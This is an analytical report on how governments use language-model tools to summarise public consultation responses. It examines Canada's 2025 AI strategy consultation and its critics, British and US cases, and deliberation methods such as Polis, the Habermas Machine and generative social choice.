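DSIT announced that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. With 500 consultations a year, that is 150 days and £40,000 per consultation. These figures appear to cover all of the current analysis, so DSIT in effect assumed that officials would spend no time on checking.

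*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that initial tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper. That would cut the average cost to £100, which at DSIT's rates pays for less than half a day of one official's time. Four officials spent several rounds on the Scottish themes alone, so the ratio can only apply to the automated part of the work.

The savings could still be large. At the median of 19 seconds per answer, checking the 70,738 answers in the second phase of the disability benefits test would take about 370 hours, or ten weeks' work for one person. The true figure is higher, because some answers took far longer than the median. That still seems a reasonable amount of work for a major change to disability benefits, and it weakens the case for dropping the full check.

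The Department for Transport's estimate is more careful because it includes some human work. The department expects CAT to save 50–70% of the total cost of a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as one with about 15,000 responses. Users took an average of 160 minutes to review the themes for every 100 responses they read, which is small compared with the 15,000 hours the department believes CAT has saved so far. Its forecast of saving up to £4 million a year is less convincing, since it seems to assume that all 55 of its annual consultations are medium-sized, and one of the pilots, on net-zero ports, averaged 34 responses per question.

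PlanAI's headline savings cover only one part of the process. Some authorities needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format data and rerun the tool until the output was usable. MHCLG Digital does not say how long those authorities would have taken to do the work by hand, so their overall saving is unclear. Much of the preparation should be quicker the second time, but a council with only a few hundred comments might do better to have staff read them without the tool.

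The builders evaluated their own tools, but they published unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. Makinson and colleagues included the counts that show the top two themes changing places, and the Department for Transport printed its blind results beside the more favorable ones. DSIT's press release and Google's marketing, where most people will read the claims, were less careful. An outside evaluator would have been more likely to insist that reviewers work without seeing Consult's labels.

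How much money a tool saves also depends on what officials would have done without it. The Department for Transport compared CAT with careful human analysis of every response, but departments sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a very large consultation. In those cases CAT saves less money but includes responses that nobody would have analysed. Eddie Clark, a public law lecturer in Wellington quoted by RNZ, points out that New Zealand's parliament handled more than 100,000 submissions on a 2021 bill before such tools were widely available. Clark thinks staff could still do this if governments gave them the time and money.

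## Consultations on AI policy in Canada, the United States and Britain

Canada's government decided that reading every submission on its new national AI strategy by hand would take too long, although it had about a ninth as many to read as New Zealand's parliament did in 2021. This evidence comes from a consultation on AI policy itself, unlike the evidence from consultations on driving tests and gas heaters.

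Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) ran the consultation from October 1 to 31, 2025. It posted 26 questions online under eight headings, including research and talent, commercialization, and public trust. More than 11,300 participants sent over 64,600 answers, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Meanwhile, a task force of 28 people from universities, companies, think tanks and non-profit groups wrote 32 reports.

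### From 64,600 answers to a report

ISED analysed the answers with SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built a classification pipeline around four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and staff checked the results at several stages. ISED used the same approach for the task force reports.

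ISED acknowledges that it used the language-model pipeline's output in drafting the published report, "with elements paraphrased or taken directly", but it does not mark those passages. The acknowledgement appears twice in a row in almost the same words.

Using four models could have been a strength, since the food-benefits study showed that places where models disagree are good places for a person to look. ISED doesn't explain whether it compared the four models' labels in this way or gave each model a different step.

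ISED also does not explain its main measure of quality, "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents". This could mean that reviewers accepted nine in ten labels, that nine in ten answers had at least one correct label, or only that the software put nine in ten answers in a specific category instead of under "other". ISED does not say how many answers were checked or whether reviewers saw the models' labels first, as they did in Britain, where this probably raised the tools' scores. If one answer in ten had a wrong label, about 6,500 answers would be affected. Even with a good overall rate, most labels for rare themes could be wrong.

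ISED consulted outside research experts, who suggested using the task force reports to "refine the search for meaningful minority opinions". This makes some sense, because the software can match a brief public comment with an expert's longer discussion of the same point. But it favours minority views that experts share, and would not help the software find a warning that none of the 28 task force members raised. ISED does not list the minority opinions that the search found.

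The finished report has no counts for any theme. It uses phrases such as "strongly emphasized" and "many" instead, and a minister reading it can't tell whether "many" means 50 people or 5,000. Some sentences don't mention respondents. For example, the statement that Canada faces significant gaps in AI infrastructure appears as fact among the findings from the public, though it is presumably what some respondents thought.

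Each finding is also based on answers from only some of the participants. On average, participants answered fewer than six of the 26 questions, and about 2,500 people, or 22% of participants, answered each question. ISED does not give the number for each question, so a finding about defence, for example, could be based on far fewer answers.

The questions also shaped the themes. The first finding is that respondents wanted Canada to attract, retain and develop top AI talent. One question asked what efforts Canada needed "to attract, develop and retain top AI talent", and people who answered it could hardly avoid the theme. The 26 questions asked where, how and with what support Canada should adopt AI faster, but none asked whether it should. People who objected to the whole idea had to fit their objection into an answer about something else, and a pipeline that sorts answers by question could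 easily treat it as a side issue.

Similarly, ISED reports a "general consensus" that people will trust AI only if it is governed openly and accountably, with the help of certification, independent audits and AI literacy programs. Nobody asked participants whether they agreed with that list. Some proposed audits, others literacy programs, and those who doubted that audits would help may have skipped the question. The report doesn't record whether anyone warned, as the statistician did, that audits could leave employers with the same few systems.

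### Who answered

About 83% of participants responded as individuals and 17% for an organization. Just over half called themselves interested Canadians, 19% represented businesses and 13% were academics or researchers. ISED knows little else about them.

Its age table covers 3,146 respondents. Of these, 245 chose "I prefer not to say", which leaves 2,901 who gave an age, and 120 of them were under 25. Let N be the number of participants, k the number known to be under 25, and m the number whose age is unknown. The true share of under-25s must lie between

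k / N and (k + m) / N.

With N = 11,300, k = 120 and m = 11,300 − 2,901 = 8,399, the range is 1.1% (if none of the other 8,399 was under 25) to 75.4% (if all were).

Neither extreme is plausible. Among those who gave an age, 4% were under 25. If the share was the same among people who left the question blank, 4% of all participants were under 25. If it was twice as high, the total would be about 7%. Both totals are guesses, because the other 8,000 or so participants did not give their age. ISED's table gives percentages of the 3,146 who did, without any warning about the rest.

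Nearly the same number, 3,132, gave their organization's location, so perhaps both questions were in a part of the form that most people skipped. Only 7.6% of them were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. Quebecers may have been less likely to respond at all, or less likely to fill in that part of the form.

The sector table is easier to misread. ISED describes it as showing the sectors in which 1,860 participants work, but the question was "What sector does your organization fall under?" Organizations made up 17% of the 11,300 participants, or about 1,900, so the table probably covers most of them and few of the individuals. Its rows add up to 2,773, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one sector. The 645 who chose technology are 35% of those who answered the question, but less than 6% of all participants.

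A shorter web page with nearly the same title, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, leaves out the base for its percentages. It mentions more than 11,000 Canadians and then lists technology at 35%, which wrongly suggests that about a third of them worked in that sector. It also lists academia at 12% instead of the full report's 13%, and health care at 10% instead of 12%. These look like copying errors, since the page's figures match those one row further down the report's table. The errors are minor, but anyone could have caught them by comparing two short lists, which is much easier than checking a model's labels.

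More complete tables would have described the participants better, but they would still not have been a representative sample of the country, because all of them had chosen to take part.

### A rival count, by keyword

ISED gave no numbers, so the technology news site BetaKit downloaded the responses and counted words for *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, published in April 2026. Staff took four themes from ISED's summary, used a text-analysis tool to find common terms, and edited these into a list of keywords for each theme. They then used a short program to search the submissions for the keywords.

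| Theme | Share of entries with a keyword |
|---|---|
| Economic benefits | 35.6% |
| Harms of any kind | 34.6% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

BetaKit concluded that Canadians were as concerned about harms as they were excited about economic benefits. The count can't support that, because it measures which words people used, not what they thought. An answer saying that AI would bring no economic growth would count towards economic benefits, and one saying that privacy fears were exaggerated would count towards harms. A single answer can count towards both. The one-point gap between the first two rows also depends on how many words the staff put on each list.

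The wording of the questions also affected the keyword count. One question was about how to keep Canadian research "ethically grounded", so an answer that repeated the phrase could count as a concern about ethical harm. Another was about the "business enabling environment", and "environment" was one of the ten most common groups of words in the responses. Unless BetaKit excluded such phrases, it may have counted some answers about taxes and investment as worries about pollution.

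If "harms of any kind" combines the ethical and environmental lists, about 24% of entries contained words from both, or nine in ten of the entries with an environmental word. That overlap is oddly high. It seems likelier that the ethical list was very broad than that people who worry about data centres nearly always worry about ethics too.

ISED's summary kept the order of its eight headings, which ISED had chosen before anyone responded, so the order doesn't show what mattered most to respondents. BetaKit also suggested that productivity might matter less to them than ISED implied, but its reason was that adoption across industry and government came second in the summary.

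Despite these limits, the count is useful because it shows that words about harm were roughly as common as words about growth, which a reader of ISED's list of "key recommendations" might not expect. BetaKit explained its method in a few sentences, and anyone with the data could repeat it. When BetaKit asked the minister's office how the government's pipeline had weighted the responses, a spokesperson did not answer and pointed to the published summary and data.

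Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who had taken part in an earlier federal consultation, was less troubled by the missing numbers. She told BetaKit that such exercises are meant to take "a pulse" of priorities and that she would expect a report to give only a flavour of the discussion. That fairly describes many such reports, but it is a weaker defence here because ISED also claimed "comprehensive representation of all perspectives".

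### Smoothed disagreement and an undisclosed method

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist compared ISED's summary of the task force reports with the reports themselves. He uploaded all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. The chatbots' summaries were blunter than ISED's. In them, experts argued that Canada's problem was a failure to turn research into products. Some blamed slow government procurement and funding decisions, and some thought grants had shielded companies from the market. The experts agreed that trust was essential but disagreed about regulation. Some wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms. Geist found that ISED had softened these arguments into a list of balanced priorities.

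An obvious weakness of his test is that he asked two models to look for disagreement, which may have made them more likely to report it. ISED may have given its models different instructions, which can change a summary a good deal. But the expert reports are public, so readers can check his examples, and at least one other reader came to a similar view. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* quotes Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser to the department, who had looked through some of the reports and found that the experts mostly agreed on the problems but not on the solutions.

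Geist's comparison covers 28 experts, not the 11,300 participants. It gives reason to suspect that the public's disagreements were played down too, but doesn't prove that they were. It also doesn't show that the models were responsible, because disagreements could have been played down in the pipeline, in the drafting or in the approval of the final text, and officials wrote balanced summaries long before they had language models.

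ISED's account of the public responses describes stakeholders as "divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks", and reports that skepticism about building national AI champions "runs deep". But it doesn't indicate how many stakeholders were on each side, and its conclusion is mostly about what participants wanted in common.

In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost objected that the summary sets incompatible proposals side by side, and called the result a "false consensus". The summary includes robust regulation in one place and streamlined regulation to speed up construction in another, with no indication of how many people wanted each or how the government would choose.

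The larger complaint was about method. ISED did not publish its prompts, categories or thresholds, or describe how staff had checked the output. Attard-Frost doubted that the work would survive scientific peer review. That is a high standard for a government summary, but the missing details are ordinary. ISED could have answered one of the main questions with a sentence on how it had measured the 90%.

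Attard-Frost also asked what had happened to respondents' data. Respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers. ISED does not say whether it removed personal details first, or whether any data left the country. Three of the four models came from US companies, although ISED described the project as "Canadian-centred AI adoption". The minister later told a parliamentary committee that the work had been done on a government system, which partly answers the question of where the data went.

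Even so, Attard-Frost accepted that automation has a role in consultations with thousands of respondents, if governments use it rigorously. So did Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. She told The Canadian Press that she would have been surprised if the government were not using AI (Karadeglija, 2025, *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*). Scassa thought it well suited to identifying themes, letter-writing campaigns and the general tone of comments. She was more worried that a system might treat polished submissions from industry differently from emotional ones by people afraid for their jobs. ISED has published nothing that shows whether this happened, although it could have compared error rates for organizations and individuals, as British officials did for people with and without disabilities.

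### Open data, and some confusion about it

Unlike most other critics, Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, praised ISED for disclosing its use of AI and for publishing the raw responses along with the summary. She suspected that other governments had used such tools without telling anyone. She pointed out that Geist could make his criticism only because the expert reports were available immediately, without a freedom-of-information request. BetaKit's count depended on the same openness.

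The government seemed unsure what it had released. On February 2, 2026, the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, told MPs that the expert reports and "summaries" of the public's contributions had gone online that day. When the MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas asked whether anyone could now read the submissions online, Solomon said yes, according to the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2026). Later in the meeting, Blanchette-Joncas looked at the website and found only a summary. Solomon replied that he had promised summaries, and that the government would not publish the names of 11,000 Canadians. Openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research in the 45th Parliament* records the exchange.

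Yet the catalogue entry for the full set of responses, ISED (2026), gives that same day as the publication date. Solomon was apparently defending a refusal to publish the responses while his department was publishing them without names. Geist, too, wrote that week that the public responses were not available.

Attard-Frost noted that someone might identify people from the published dataset, because it still contains descriptions of their jobs and employers, as well as personal stories. The 58-year-old in the invented consultation, for example, might not want a future employer to read that they had gone a year without an interview.

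Respondents can use the dataset to check that the government received their answers. ISED did not link the statements in its report to the responses behind them, so anyone who wanted to know how many people made the "calls for stronger IP laws" would have to search the responses and count, as BetaKit did.

Scassa also examined how the summary treated regulation. In the body of the report, respondents ask for "meaningful regulation", strict rules on generative AI with penalties, and liability laws. She found that the conclusion mostly reduced these requests to regulatory clarity, certification, audits and literacy, which she called a "rather convenient consensus" around what the government was probably planning anyway. She slightly overstates this, since the conclusion repeats the call for strict liability laws under security. But it omits the penalties, and a busy minister is more likely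 to read the conclusion than the body.

### The people who stayed out

On the last day of the consultation, civil society groups and individuals opposed it in an open letter to the government, *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l’Intelligence artificielle et de l’Innovation numérique* (2025). They objected to the 30-day deadline, to leading questions that favoured business, and to a task force without representatives of human rights and civil liberties groups. More than 150 people and organizations had signed by early 2026, and 275 by the end of March.

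Some of them then ran their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI, from January to March 23, 2026. Organizers offered guides for different levels of knowledge and a kit for groups that wanted to hold a local discussion and send in the results. The consultation drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several mentioned job losses, and the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory equity and human rights assessments of AI systems in the public sector.

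In a covering letter to the prime minister, which Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list, the organizers wrote that these views were missing from the official consultation because the groups had lacked the capacity to respond in time and had stayed out in protest. Twelve of the submissions came from local discussions, so more than 65 people took part, though still far fewer than 11,300.

The organizers were mainly offering arguments from people who work on rights and discrimination, so comparing the two totals is not useful. Marita, whose group had contributed, skimmed some of the submissions and found that many raised the same issues: governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright. ISED's summary covers all of these, so the boycott may not have kept many themes out of the official record. It probably did keep out detailed legal proposals, and it certainly made the official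 respondents less representative of the groups that follow AI policy most critically, which no pipeline could have corrected by labelling responses accurately.

Scassa argued that a short deadline has a similar effect even without a boycott, because large organizations can write a submission in a month more easily than small businesses, charities or people with full-time jobs can.

### Eight days or eight months

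Solomon defended the use of AI mainly by citing its speed. He told another committee that analysing the submissions took eight days with AI and would have taken eight to ten months without it, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He said that the AI summaries were "not determinative", that "real humans engaged", and that he had personally read the task force reports, but he did not claim to have read the public's responses.

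The time saved was probably less than it sounds. At the British estimate of 400 responses per analyst per month, one person would need about 28 months to analyze 11,300 submissions. Ten analysts could have finished in about three months, which is how long the government took to publish its summary. The government did not publish the strategy until June 4, 2026, more than seven months after the consultation closed. Solomon could not have known in the autumn that it would be so late, since he first meant to publish it by the end of 2025. But the delay gave staff plenty of time to read a large random sample by hand and publish the comparison.

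At the same meeting, the MP Luc Thériault alleged that people had been able to flood the consultation with AI-generated responses because it accepted anonymous ones. He offered no evidence, and Solomon did not address the point directly. ISED's report mentions "cleaning" the responses but describes no check for duplicates, fake identities or coordinated campaigns. The allegation is unproven, but nothing the government has published rules it out. Researchers could search the open dataset for near-identical answers, though this would miss reworded ones.

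Thériault also quoted a professor who likened having AI write a report on AI to a dog chewing its own tail. A model might understate criticism of AI, but nobody seems to have tested this on the Canadian responses, and ISED's summary does include warnings about an AI bubble, environmental harm and overhyped technology. A fairer test would compare the pipeline's labels with blind human labels on a few hundred critical answers.

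### What reached the strategy

In his introduction to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon writes that the strategy reflects the voices of the people who sent more than 11,000 submissions, and that its "pragmatic and prudent approach" is exactly what Canadians had asked for. But ISED's earlier summary described respondents as wanting a "cautious, sovereignty-focused approach".

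Several measures do match what the summary reported:

| Reported from the public consultation | In the strategy |
|---|---|
| A national AI literacy strategy | Free entry-level training for all Canadians |
| Canadian-controlled computing | A public supercomputer and support for large data centres |
| Risk-based certification | A "Canada Trusted AI" certification program |
| Privacy protection | New consumer privacy legislation |
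| Strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties | Online safety laws, but no general AI law |
| Stronger intellectual property laws and pay for creators | $50 million to help creators use AI |

As with American rules, a match between comments and policy does not show that the comments influenced the policy. When the summary came out, BetaKit noted that its main points echoed what Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney had advocated before the consultation. The government had already committed $2 billion to computing capacity. It may have interpreted the responses to fit its existing views, or respondents may have agreed with it on these points, which is not surprising given that it also wrote the questions.

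The mismatches between the consultation report and the strategy are more informative, and copyright is the clearest. ISED reported that creators feared unauthorized use of their work and wanted opt-in consent and fair compensation. The word "copyright" does not appear in the 50-page strategy, although the minister had promised to address the subject, according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026). A better summary would not have changed this, because the concern was already in ISED's report when ministers left it out of the strategy or postponed it.

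Regulation is a similar case. In The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), Attard-Frost described the strategy's approach to AI systems as largely voluntary, with no legal category for high-risk ones. Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer who had helped organize the People's Consultation, noted that the strategy never uses the term "human rights". Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University, thought the government was trying to cure opposition to AI with literacy programs instead of trying to understand it. The strategy commits to more on privacy, online safety and testing than its critics suggest, including $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. But its main target is for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and it is hard to see how that follows from a request for caution.

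The strategy uses population figures rather than the consultation to describe what Canadians as a whole think. According to these figures, 34% think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. Using them was the right choice, but it also means that the government pressed ahead with faster adoption despite having better evidence of public caution than its consultation could supply.

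ISED changed one thing critics had complained about. It allowed two months instead of one for its next AI consultation, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), and supplied a discussion paper.

### How other AI consultations handled their responses

Governments elsewhere have faced similar numbers of responses on AI policy, but have told the public different things about them.

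| Consultation | Responses | How officials processed them |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, national AI strategy, 2025 | 11,300 participants | Four language models and a survey tool, with staff checks |
| United States, AI Action Plan, 2025 | About 10,000 | Not explained |
| Britain, copyright and AI, 2024–25 | About 11,500 | Counted the options people chose; handling of written answers unclear |
| Canada, AI in the public service, 2024 | 283 | Microsoft Copilot, with staff review |

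In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It later published the comments online, but as far as is publicly known, it has not explained how its staff read them or whether they used a language model. Since it was not proposing a rule, it had no legal duty to respond to the comments.

Outsiders did some of the sorting instead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used a language model to extract recommendations from the submissions for a searchable database. Such work can show what people asked for and make it easier to compare that with the final plan, but it can't show what officials read or why they chose as they did. Many commenters had written about copyright, but the plan, like Canada's strategy, didn't address it.

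Britain's consultation on copyright and AI ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The government proposed to let AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, and it asked people to choose between this and other options. In a progress statement in December 2025, it reported that 88% of those who answered the question online wanted developers to need a licence in every case, while 3% backed the government's proposal.

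Canada's report lacks figures like these. No language model was needed to produce them, because respondents had chosen an option themselves. The figures made it very hard for ministers to claim a consensus behind their proposal. They do not measure public opinion, since writers, musicians and other rights holders had strong reasons to respond. They also do not show how officials worked through the written answers, or whether the science department, which helped to run the consultation and built Consult, used that tool.

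ISED could have added a few closed questions of the same kind to its form, for example on whether the law should require independent audits of high-risk AI systems. A tally of the answers would have shown readers how many participants supported the idea and how many opposed it. Campaigns could have skewed the tally, and it would have left out people's reasons, but ISED could have used the models mainly to summarize those.

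Canada's earlier consultation, on AI in the federal public service, was much smaller. It drew 219 submissions from individuals and 64 from organizations in September and October 2024. Staff removed the names of people and companies, then used Microsoft Copilot to help synthesize the submissions and draft the report, according to the Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*. The strategy team reviewed and fact-checked the text. ISED has not described removing names before its models processed the 2025 responses.

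Like its successor, the 2024 report attributes views to "many participants" or "some respondents" without giving counts. With 283 submissions, counting by hand would have been easy. At the British rate, one analyst could have read everything in about three weeks, so Copilot can't have saved much time.

The 2024 figures on who took part are far more complete. Of the individuals, 20% said they had a disability and 12% preferred not to say, so the true share lies between 20% and 32%, a narrower range than 1% to 75%. This may be partly because the Treasury Board Secretariat offered "prefer not to say" as an answer and reported it with the other answers.

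According to the report, participants in 2024 commonly suggested that the government could use AI to analyse feedback from public consultations. Many also wanted to keep AI out of certain areas, including political decision-making and policy recommendations.

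## Gathering views through AI interviews, deliberation and simulated respondents

In the consultations on AI policy in Canada, the United States and Britain, people wrote in once, and any use of a language model came afterwards. Nobody could ask the retired statistician whether the government should drop the audits or design them differently. Models can also be used earlier, to interview people or to draft statements for them to criticize and vote on. Some researchers have even had models comment in people's place.

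### Interviews run by a model

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has run the largest recent exercise of this kind about AI. Its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, works in three stages (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers first give Claude their aims, hypotheses and advice on good interviewing, and edit the interview plan it drafts. Claude then holds a 10 to 15 minute text conversation with each person, asking the planned questions and choosing follow-ups based on the person's answers. Finally, researchers use Claude and a separate analysis tool to group the transcripts into themes.

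In a first test, the tool interviewed 1,250 professionals recruited through websites for paid online tasks. Nearly 98% rated their satisfaction with the conversation at least five out of seven. This shows that people can tolerate the format, but paid participants are probably easier to satisfy than people with a grievance against a government ministry.

The main exercise followed in December 2025, when Anthropic spent one week inviting people with Claude.ai accounts to an interview. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and how its development might go against their vision or values.

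The follow-up questions affected the results. Many people first talked about getting more done at work, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. Claude then classified each person by one main hope. Better work was the most common at 19%, while 11% wanted free time. The gap would presumably have been wider if the interviews had stopped at the first answer.

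An interviewer like this could ask the statistician what the government should do about the audits, which could settle the "unclear" stance. It could also lead people to particular answers. If it kept asking the statistician about unfair rejections, the transcript might read like another complaint about discrimination. Because people get different follow-up questions, the number who mention a subject also depends partly on whom the interviewer asked about it.

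People raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common were unreliable output (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). Anthropic classed 67% of people as positive about AI overall.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results. It recruited only people who already used its product, used that product to ask the questions and sort the answers, and chose which quotes to publish. It acknowledges that recruiting existing users and asking about hopes before fears may have made the answers more positive. It also has a commercial reason to want honest complaints, since it uses the answers to improve its models. Nearly 12% of people thought AI was too restricted, which is useful to a company designing a chatbot but is weak evidence of what the law should require.

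A survey that Anthropic commissioned at about the same time allows a rough check. It covered 51,993 Americans from the polling company YouGov's online panel, with responses weighted to match the population (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Claude users worldwide | Americans aged 16 and over, including people who don't use AI |
| How they reported fears | In their own words | By choosing from a list of 20 |
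| Worried about jobs | 22% (25% in North America) | 64% |

The gap of about 40 points is partly due to who took part. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. If Claude users resemble the daily users, this accounts for about ten points. Much of the rest probably comes from the format, because people tick a fear on a list more readily than they bring it up themselves. The interview percentages therefore measure how many users thought to mention a view, and a ministry shouldn't read them as the share of people who hold it.

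The survey also shows how much a company could miss by listening only to its users. It found that 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it, the lowest figure for any institution listed. In the interviews, 15% of people raised weak regulation or oversight as a concern. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both results.

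The interviews were better at showing how a person's views relate to each other. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. Listing hopes and fears separately can make people who have both look like two opposing camps.

In its report on the interviews, Anthropic mostly promised more research, including a study of Claude's effects on users' wellbeing, and listed no changes to Claude. The tool remains in use, and Anthropic has a separate privacy notice for interviews completed after March 23, 2026.

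### Polis and votes on other people's statements

Polis, an online system older than today's chatbots, lets people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. They can reply to a statement only by submitting another. Governments in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere have used Polis for national policy, according to *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025).

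Polis groups people using only their votes, so this step doesn't need a language model. It records each person's votes as a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It then finds the two combinations of statements on which people's votes differ most, and uses them to place everyone on a flat map, where people who vote alike end up close together. A clustering program divides the people on the map into groups, and Polis reports which statements set each group apart and which have support in every group.

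To find statements with support across groups, Polis estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees, and multiplies the estimates. For a group in which v people voted on a statement and a of them agreed, the estimate is

(a + 1) / (v + 2).

Suppose 100 people vote on hiring audits and fall into groups of 80 and 20. All 80 people in the larger group agree that every employer should have to be audited, but only two in the smaller group do. The statement's score is 81/82 × 3/22 = 0.13. A milder statement, that applicants should know when software has judged them, gets agreement from 56 of the 80 and 15 of the 20, so its score is 57/82 × 16/22 = 0.51. The milder statement ranks far higher even though fewer people agree with it overall (71, compared with 82).

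On Polis, hundreds of people could vote on the statistician's warning, and supporters and opponents of audits might both agree with it. A list of themes would count the warning only once, whatever anyone else thought of it. But statements submitted late to Polis get fewer votes, and fake accounts can distort the results. Because Polis multiplies the levels of agreement across groups, twenty fake accounts that vote together can form their own group and give a low score to a statement that everyone else supports.

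### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Unlike Polis, which selects from what participants wrote, the Habermas Machine writes new text. Google DeepMind built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, who discussed social and political questions in small groups.

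Each person first writes an opinion. A language model drafts many group statements, and another model, trained on people's earlier ratings, predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the rankings. It compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft that beats every other one wins. The rule also has a way to resolve cycles, such as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The members then read the leading drafts and write criticisms, the model revises the text, and the members judge the result themselves.

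Suppose five people rank three drafts on hiring audits: audits for everyone, audits for large employers only, and no audits. Two people rank them in that order and two in the reverse order. The fifth prefers audits for large employers only, then audits for everyone. The large-employer draft beats each of the others by three to two, although only one person ranks it first.

When participants compared the machine's statements with ones written by human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Most of those mediators were ordinary participants with a cash incentive to write well, so the result doesn't show that the machine can replace a professional. Tessler and colleagues also found that the discussions left groups less divided, while people who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. This suggests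 that the drafting and criticism had an effect beyond that of reading other people's opinions.

A statement written to win approval can leave out whatever people disagree about, as Attard-Frost accused Canada's summary of doing. Here, though, participants could object before the text was final, and a study of the wording found that the revised statements gave dissenters a prominent place. But the groups had only about five members, so one person with an unusual argument made up about a fifth of the group and might not be represented as well among 11,300 people.

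*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should instead support the human relationships in democratic discussion. In Tessler and colleagues' groups, people exchanged text through a machine and didn't have to persuade or get to know one another. This is a loss for a citizens' assembly, but a smaller one for a consultation, where respondents normally never meet. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that participants need to be representative and take part in good faith.

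### A guarantee for groups that agree

A single statement suits a group that can find common ground. For deeper disagreements, Fish, Gölz and colleagues designed a method that produces several statements, which may contradict each other. Their paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2023), calls the method generative because a model can write any statement, not only choose from a list. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the method as the only one so far with a proven guarantee of representation.

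Suppose 100 people have given their views on hiring audits, and a minister will read five statements. Each statement should represent 20 people. The method assigns each person to one statement, and people could rate from 0 to 6 how well any statement captures their view.

The popular version of the guarantee is that any group of 20 who agree will get a statement of their own. The actual guarantee is weaker. With n people and k statements, write uᵢ(α) for person i's rating of statement α, and ω(i) for the statement assigned to that person. There must be no group S of at least n/k people, no possible statement α and no rating θ for which

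uᵢ(α) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

In the example, if a group of people would all give the same possible statement a 6, even one that nobody has written, at most 19 of them can end up with a statement they rate lower. So at least 41 people in a group of 60 are guaranteed a statement they rate 6, but only one person in a group of 20 is.

The method builds the list in rounds. In each round, it looks for the statement with the highest possible 20th-highest rating among people without an assigned statement. It assigns that statement to the 20 of them who rate it highest, then repeats the process with the rest.

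To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement 6, but each ends up with a statement they rate lower. In the round when the first of them was removed, all 20 were still waiting, so a statement with a 20th-highest rating of 6 was available. The method must have chosen one at least as good, so the 20 people it removed must all have rated that statement 6. One of them belonged to the group, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group ended up with something lower.

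Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 want compulsory audits, 37 oppose them because of the cost, and three share the statistician's warning. Three statements cover the 60 supporters, and a fourth covers 20 of the opponents. The fifth has to cover the remaining 17 opponents and the three who share the warning. A bland compromise that all 20 rate 3 would beat a clear statement that 17 rate 6 and three rate 2, because the method ranks statements by the lowest rating among the 20. The guarantee would still hold, but the five statements would probably leave out the warning.

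By design, the guarantee does not protect small groups. With five statements and as many participants as Canada's consultation had, it covers only groups of at least 2,260 people. Protecting a view held by 1% of participants would take 100 statements. An agency that wants to collect every good argument, as in notice-and-comment rulemaking, needs a different method.

The proof also assumes that the model can write the best possible statement for any set of people and predict perfectly how each person would rate it. Suppose 20 people share the statistician's warning, but the model wrongly predicts that they would rate a general statement about fairness at 6. The method assigns them to that statement and removes them from consideration, so the model never writes a statement expressing their warning. Even with perfect predictions, the guarantee treats one statement as a person's whole view and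 covers only the people who took part.

Fish and colleagues measured these errors with GPT-4o. Its predicted ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, and when two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. They then ran the whole process on abortion policy, collecting opinions from one sample of 100 Americans and ratings of the five statements from a new sample of 100.

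| | Full method | One plain request to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of assigned statement (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
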